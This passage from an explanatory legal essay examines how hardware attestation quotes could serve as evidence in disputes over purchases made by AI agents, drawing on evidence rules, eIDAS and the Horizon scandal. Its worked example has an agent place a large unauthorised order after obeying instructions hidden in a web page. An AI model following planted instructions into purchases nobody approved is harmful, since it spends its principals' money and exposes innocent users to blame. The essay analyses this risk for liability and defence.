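To show that its procedure worked, the supplier would have to explain how it registered the laptop's key, whether somebody could have relayed the quote, and what flaws researchers had published in that model of TPM. It would also have to show that it followed the procedure. If its website collected quotes but filled orders without checking them, a judge might reasonably give the procedure little weight.

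A "person" under the act can be a company. For example, the comments treat purchase orders from a computer programmed to reorder stock as acts of the business that uses it. The supplier therefore has to connect the order to the employer's system but doesn't have to connect it to Dana.

It is therefore especially important to distinguish a misled agent from a stolen password. If a planted web page misled the employer's own agent, the order still came from the employer's tool, and section 9 probably attributes it to the employer. If a thief copied the employer's password and placed the order with a different program on a different computer, the order wasn't the employer's act. The supplier's ordinary login records could look the same in both cases. A quote that covers the order, signed with a key the employer registered, is good evidence that the order went through the employer's laptop.

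The case is harder if malware on the laptop placed the order, because a stranger caused the order but the employer's own chip signed it. The attestation quote doesn't help the judge decide, and the contract between the two companies probably matters more.

Attestation is weak evidence for attributing the order to Dana personally. If her employer wanted to dismiss her or recover its loss from her, it would have to prove what she did.

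### How far a quote moves the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

LR = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

odds afterwards = LR × odds before

The figures in this example are illustrative. Before seeing the attestation quote, a judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Dana knowingly placed the order on her laptop. The judge sees a 40 percent chance that someone or something else placed it through her laptop, such as a colleague, malware or a planted web page, and a 10 percent chance that it came from another machine without going through Dana's laptop.

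Suppose a valid quote would accompany the order 98 percent of the time if it went through the laptop. If it didn't, somebody would have had to extract the TPM's key to produce the quote, and the judge puts the chance of that at 0.1 percent. For the question "was it this machine?", the calculation is

LR = 0.98 / 0.001 = 980

The odds that the order came from the laptop rise from 9:1 to 8,820:1. The chance that it came from elsewhere falls from 10 percent to about 0.01 percent.

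For the question "was it Dana?", the judge has to consider how often the quote would appear if it wasn't her. In four fifths of those cases the order still went through her laptop:

P(quote | not Dana) = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.784

LR = 0.98 / 0.784 ≈ 1.25

The probability that it was Dana rises from 50 percent to about 56 percent. This rise comes entirely from ruling out other machines, so the ratio would still be 1.25 even with a TPM that nobody could break.

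A less secure TPM would greatly weaken the evidence about the machine but barely change the evidence about Dana. If researchers had published a cheap attack on this TPM and the judge raised the 0.1 percent to 5 percent, the ratio for the machine would drop from 980 to about 20, while the ratio for Dana would drop from 1.25 to 1.23.

An approval on a separate device that displayed the price and checked a fingerprint would be much stronger evidence. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance of finding such an approval if Dana was knowingly involved and a 5 percent chance if she wasn't, since a relative could have enrolled a thumb, for instance. The approval is then 19 times as likely if she was involved. Assuming the two kinds of evidence fail for unrelated reasons, it raises the probability that it was Dana from 56 percent to about 96 percent.

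The one-in-a-thousand chance of a false quote concerns key extraction from a laptop, and the chance that it wasn't Dana is still 44 percent. A careless lawyer could mislead a jury by presenting the first figure as the chance that Dana is innocent.

### Showing care or breach

Attestation is more useful when the dispute is about whether a company ran the software it promised. Suppose the agent's developer advertised a check that blocked any order above $5,000. If the employer sues the developer, a measurement from 3 p.m. could show whether the program on the laptop included that check. The evidence could favour either side, since the record might show that the check ran correctly but with a limit that somebody at the company had raised to $50,000.

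Where the contract promises only that a particular safeguard or model will run, attestation may decide the claim. A claim of carelessness also depends on whether a sensible company would have relied on that safeguard. Jin and colleagues' filter ran every time and still missed nearly half of the unsafe content. The parties would need test results and expert witnesses to show whether using it was reasonable, and attestation would add almost nothing to that evidence.

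Sokolov treats a failed check, where the measurements don't match and the verdict is Contested, as evidence of a discrepancy rather than a lack of evidence. A court should still ask about innocent causes. If the company installed a routine security update and nobody added its hash to the approved list, a machine that nobody had tampered with would fail the check.

Records of refused actions can also help show that a company took care. Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, an individual submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, proposes a control point between agents and their tools that signs a receipt whenever it allows or denies an action. If a company's spending limit failed one day, two years of signed refusals would be good evidence that it had worked before.

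Companies may also lose or delete the relevant records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. An employer that deleted its agent's logs in a routine clean-up, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, would normally avoid that instruction. The supplier should therefore keep its own copy of the quote.

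### Who has to prove it

A convincing attestation quote puts practical pressure on the employer to explain itself, but the supplier still has the burden of proof. Even Rule 902(13) shifts only a small part of the work, by leaving the employer to challenge the record's authenticity.

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 required courts to presume that a signature verified with a licensed authority's certificate belonged to the person named in the certificate. Few people used the system, and Utah repealed the act in 2006. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, contains no such presumption, so courts in those states weigh a hardware signature along with the other evidence.

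Banks have a stronger rule for business payments. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. The customer can avoid this by proving that the fraud didn't come from its own staff, systems or information leaked from a source it controlled, but a company that has just been hacked will find this very hard to prove.

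A supplier could write something similar into its terms. Dana's employer might agree to treat any order of up to $5,000 as its own if the order carries a valid quote from a registered laptop. The employer would then accept the risk of malware, and might get faster delivery or better credit in return. Erik P compares agents to a customer who uses a Citibank card in another bank's cash machine. The machine pays out on Saturday, and the banks use the record to settle on Monday. This works because the banks agreed on the rules in advance, and an attestation scheme would need the same kind of agreement.

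If an injured person sues under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If an agent had deleted Dana's family photographs, its developer would risk that presumption by withholding the agent's records. But the duty covers only evidence the developer has, so a developer that never measured anything has no attestation quotes to disclose.

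### European signatures and seals

The EU's eIDAS regulation directly gives legal effects to certain electronic services if they come from a "qualified" provider, a company that a national authority has approved and placed on a public list.

| Qualified service | What it identifies | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | A human being | The same effect as a handwritten signature |
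| Electronic seal | A company or other legal body | A presumption that the data is intact and its stated origin is correct |
| Time stamp | A moment | A presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data is intact |
| Electronic ledger | A sequence of records | A presumption that the order is accurate and the records are intact |

National law can add to this. In Germany, someone who disputes a declaration that carries a qualified signature has to produce facts that raise serious doubt about whether the named person made it.

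An ordinary TPM quote gets none of these benefits. A qualified signature or seal needs a signing device certified for that purpose and a qualified certificate that names a person or company, but a TPM's certificate identifies only a chip. A European court can't refuse to consider a quote merely because it is electronic, but it doesn't have to presume that anything in it is true.

Dana's employer could combine the two systems by putting its qualified seal on each order and having a qualified provider time-stamp the laptop's quote. The regulation's preamble describes companies using seals on servers and software as well as on documents, so a purchasing system could apply one automatically. The seal would identify the employer, whom the supplier wants to bill. But if malware triggered the seal, the presumption would still favour the supplier, and the employer would have to rebut it.

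### What happened when courts trusted a computer

British criminal courts show how much harm a presumption can do. The UK government explains that prosecutors once had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use a document it had produced. Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal this requirement, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had expected the presumption to work fairly.

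In the same period, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu ran for its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls in many branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted branch managers over them. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* describes how the Post Office relied on that presumption in the prosecutions. More than 900 branch managers were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

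In December 2019, in a group lawsuit led by the former branch manager Alan Bates, a High Court judge found that software errors could have caused such shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch data remotely without the managers' knowledge. The accounts carried the managers' names, but the managers had no practical way to show that somebody else might have altered the accounts. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

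In the legal commentary *Computer says guilty*, Green (2023) argues that a presumption produces injustice if it is unrealistic or if people can't realistically rebut it. The presumption that Horizon worked correctly met both conditions. The managers had to find a fault in a system that belonged to their accuser, the Post Office, which resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors.

In January 2025 the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the presumption. Probable Futures, a research project led from Northumbria University, responded that developers and prosecutors should have to prove that software is reliable. The consultation, now closed, covered only criminal cases in England and Wales, so it wouldn't affect a dispute over an invoice. Mayer Brown notes that when Parliament dropped the equivalent requirement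 for civil cases in 1995, no presumption replaced it.

### Protecting an innocent owner

A signed quote could lead a court to blame a laptop's owner wrongly, as Horizon's accounts did with branch managers. If a repair technician had copied the key from Dana's laptop, every forged order would arrive with a valid quote. Her employer would have only its own word that the orders came from somewhere else, and a jury may well find the quote more convincing.

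A court might not let the jury hear general warnings about hackers. In *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 appeal that Furman's report cites, the court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing linked it to the messages in that case. A lawyer who wanted to show a jury how researchers extract keys from TPMs could meet the same objection unless there was some sign of an attack on that particular laptop, and a careful thief leaves no sign.

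Bank cards have already raised this problem. In 2009 Alain Job lost a case in a British county court over £2,100 of cash withdrawals he denied making, after the judge accepted that somebody had used his genuine card and PIN. The next year, researchers at Cambridge showed that a thief with a stolen card could pay in shops without knowing the PIN, while the bank's records showed that the correct PIN had been entered. A record of successful authentication can therefore be wrong in a way the customer can't discover alone, although the attack didn't work at cash machines and so doesn't show that Job was right.

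Under EU payment law, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, the recorded use of a card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Legislators could adopt the same rule for agents almost word for word, and it would be sensible to do so alongside any law that required attestation.

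Supporters of attestation can fairly reply that the Post Office prosecuted people with records from its own Horizon system, which its contractor ran, whereas attestation lets outsiders check the evidence. Sokolov would have an independent verifier do this. The owner could also take the same quote and event log to another verifier, which the branch managers couldn't do with Horizon's records. Sokolov concedes that this only shifts the need for trust to the hardware maker and the verifier.

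Independence also doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has discovered, as with AMD's servers before Fabricked. So the party that relies on a quote should also have to disclose what could be wrong with it, including at least the chip's model and firmware version, every published attack on them, even those published after the order, and the verifier's list of approved values. Although Rule 707 itself wouldn't cover a quote, its draft note contains some useful questions for a judge: what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the other side can get access to it. According to the committee note to Rule 902(13), a challenger may need to hire a forensic expert. A company facing a $40,000 claim could probably justify the fee, but an individual disputing a $400 order couldn't, which is a good reason not to make individuals disprove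 quotes.

### Dana's dispute, decided twice

Suppose Dana never asked for the equipment. Her agent ordered it after following instructions hidden in a web page, and the supplier shipped it the next morning. The employer had never ordered more than $400 of supplies at a time, but it complained only when the delivery arrived four days later.

**Without attestation**, the supplier shows that the order came through the employer's account and that the delivery address was the employer's warehouse. The employer suggests that a hacker placed the order. The judge reasons that a hacker probably wouldn't have sent the equipment to the employer, and finds that the order more likely than not came from the employer's agent. The employer's best argument is that the supplier should have recognised an obvious mistake from the size of the order, but the employer's four days of silence weaken it. The supplier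 probably wins, and recovers the full price if the employer keeps the equipment or its losses on resale if the employer returns it.

Dana is in trouble inside the company because the account log has her name on it and the agent's program left no record of what it had read.

With attestation, the laptop's quote covers the order, and the cloud company's signed report covers the model's request and reply. It becomes hard to maintain that an outside hacker used a stolen password, so the employer's lawyers advise it to settle. The supplier gets roughly the same money several months sooner. Neither document affects the argument about mistake, which depends on what the supplier should have noticed.

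Attestation makes more difference afterwards. The employer has kept the full text of the request, which contains the hidden instructions and matches the hash in the cloud company's report. This clears Dana of having asked for the equipment, though the main evidence is the text itself, and the attestation only shows that nobody edited it later. The measurements also show that the laptop was running a version of the agent without the spending check its developer had promised, so the employer can claim its loss from the developer, up to whatever limit the software licence sets.

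Suppose instead that a thief copied the employer's password and placed the order from another computer, as a prank or to harm the company. Without attestation, the evidence would look much the same, and the employer might well have to pay for the order. If the two companies had agreed that every order needed an attestation quote from a registered laptop, this order would have arrived without a valid quote, and the supplier should have refused it. A supplier that shipped the goods anyway would probably lose the dispute.
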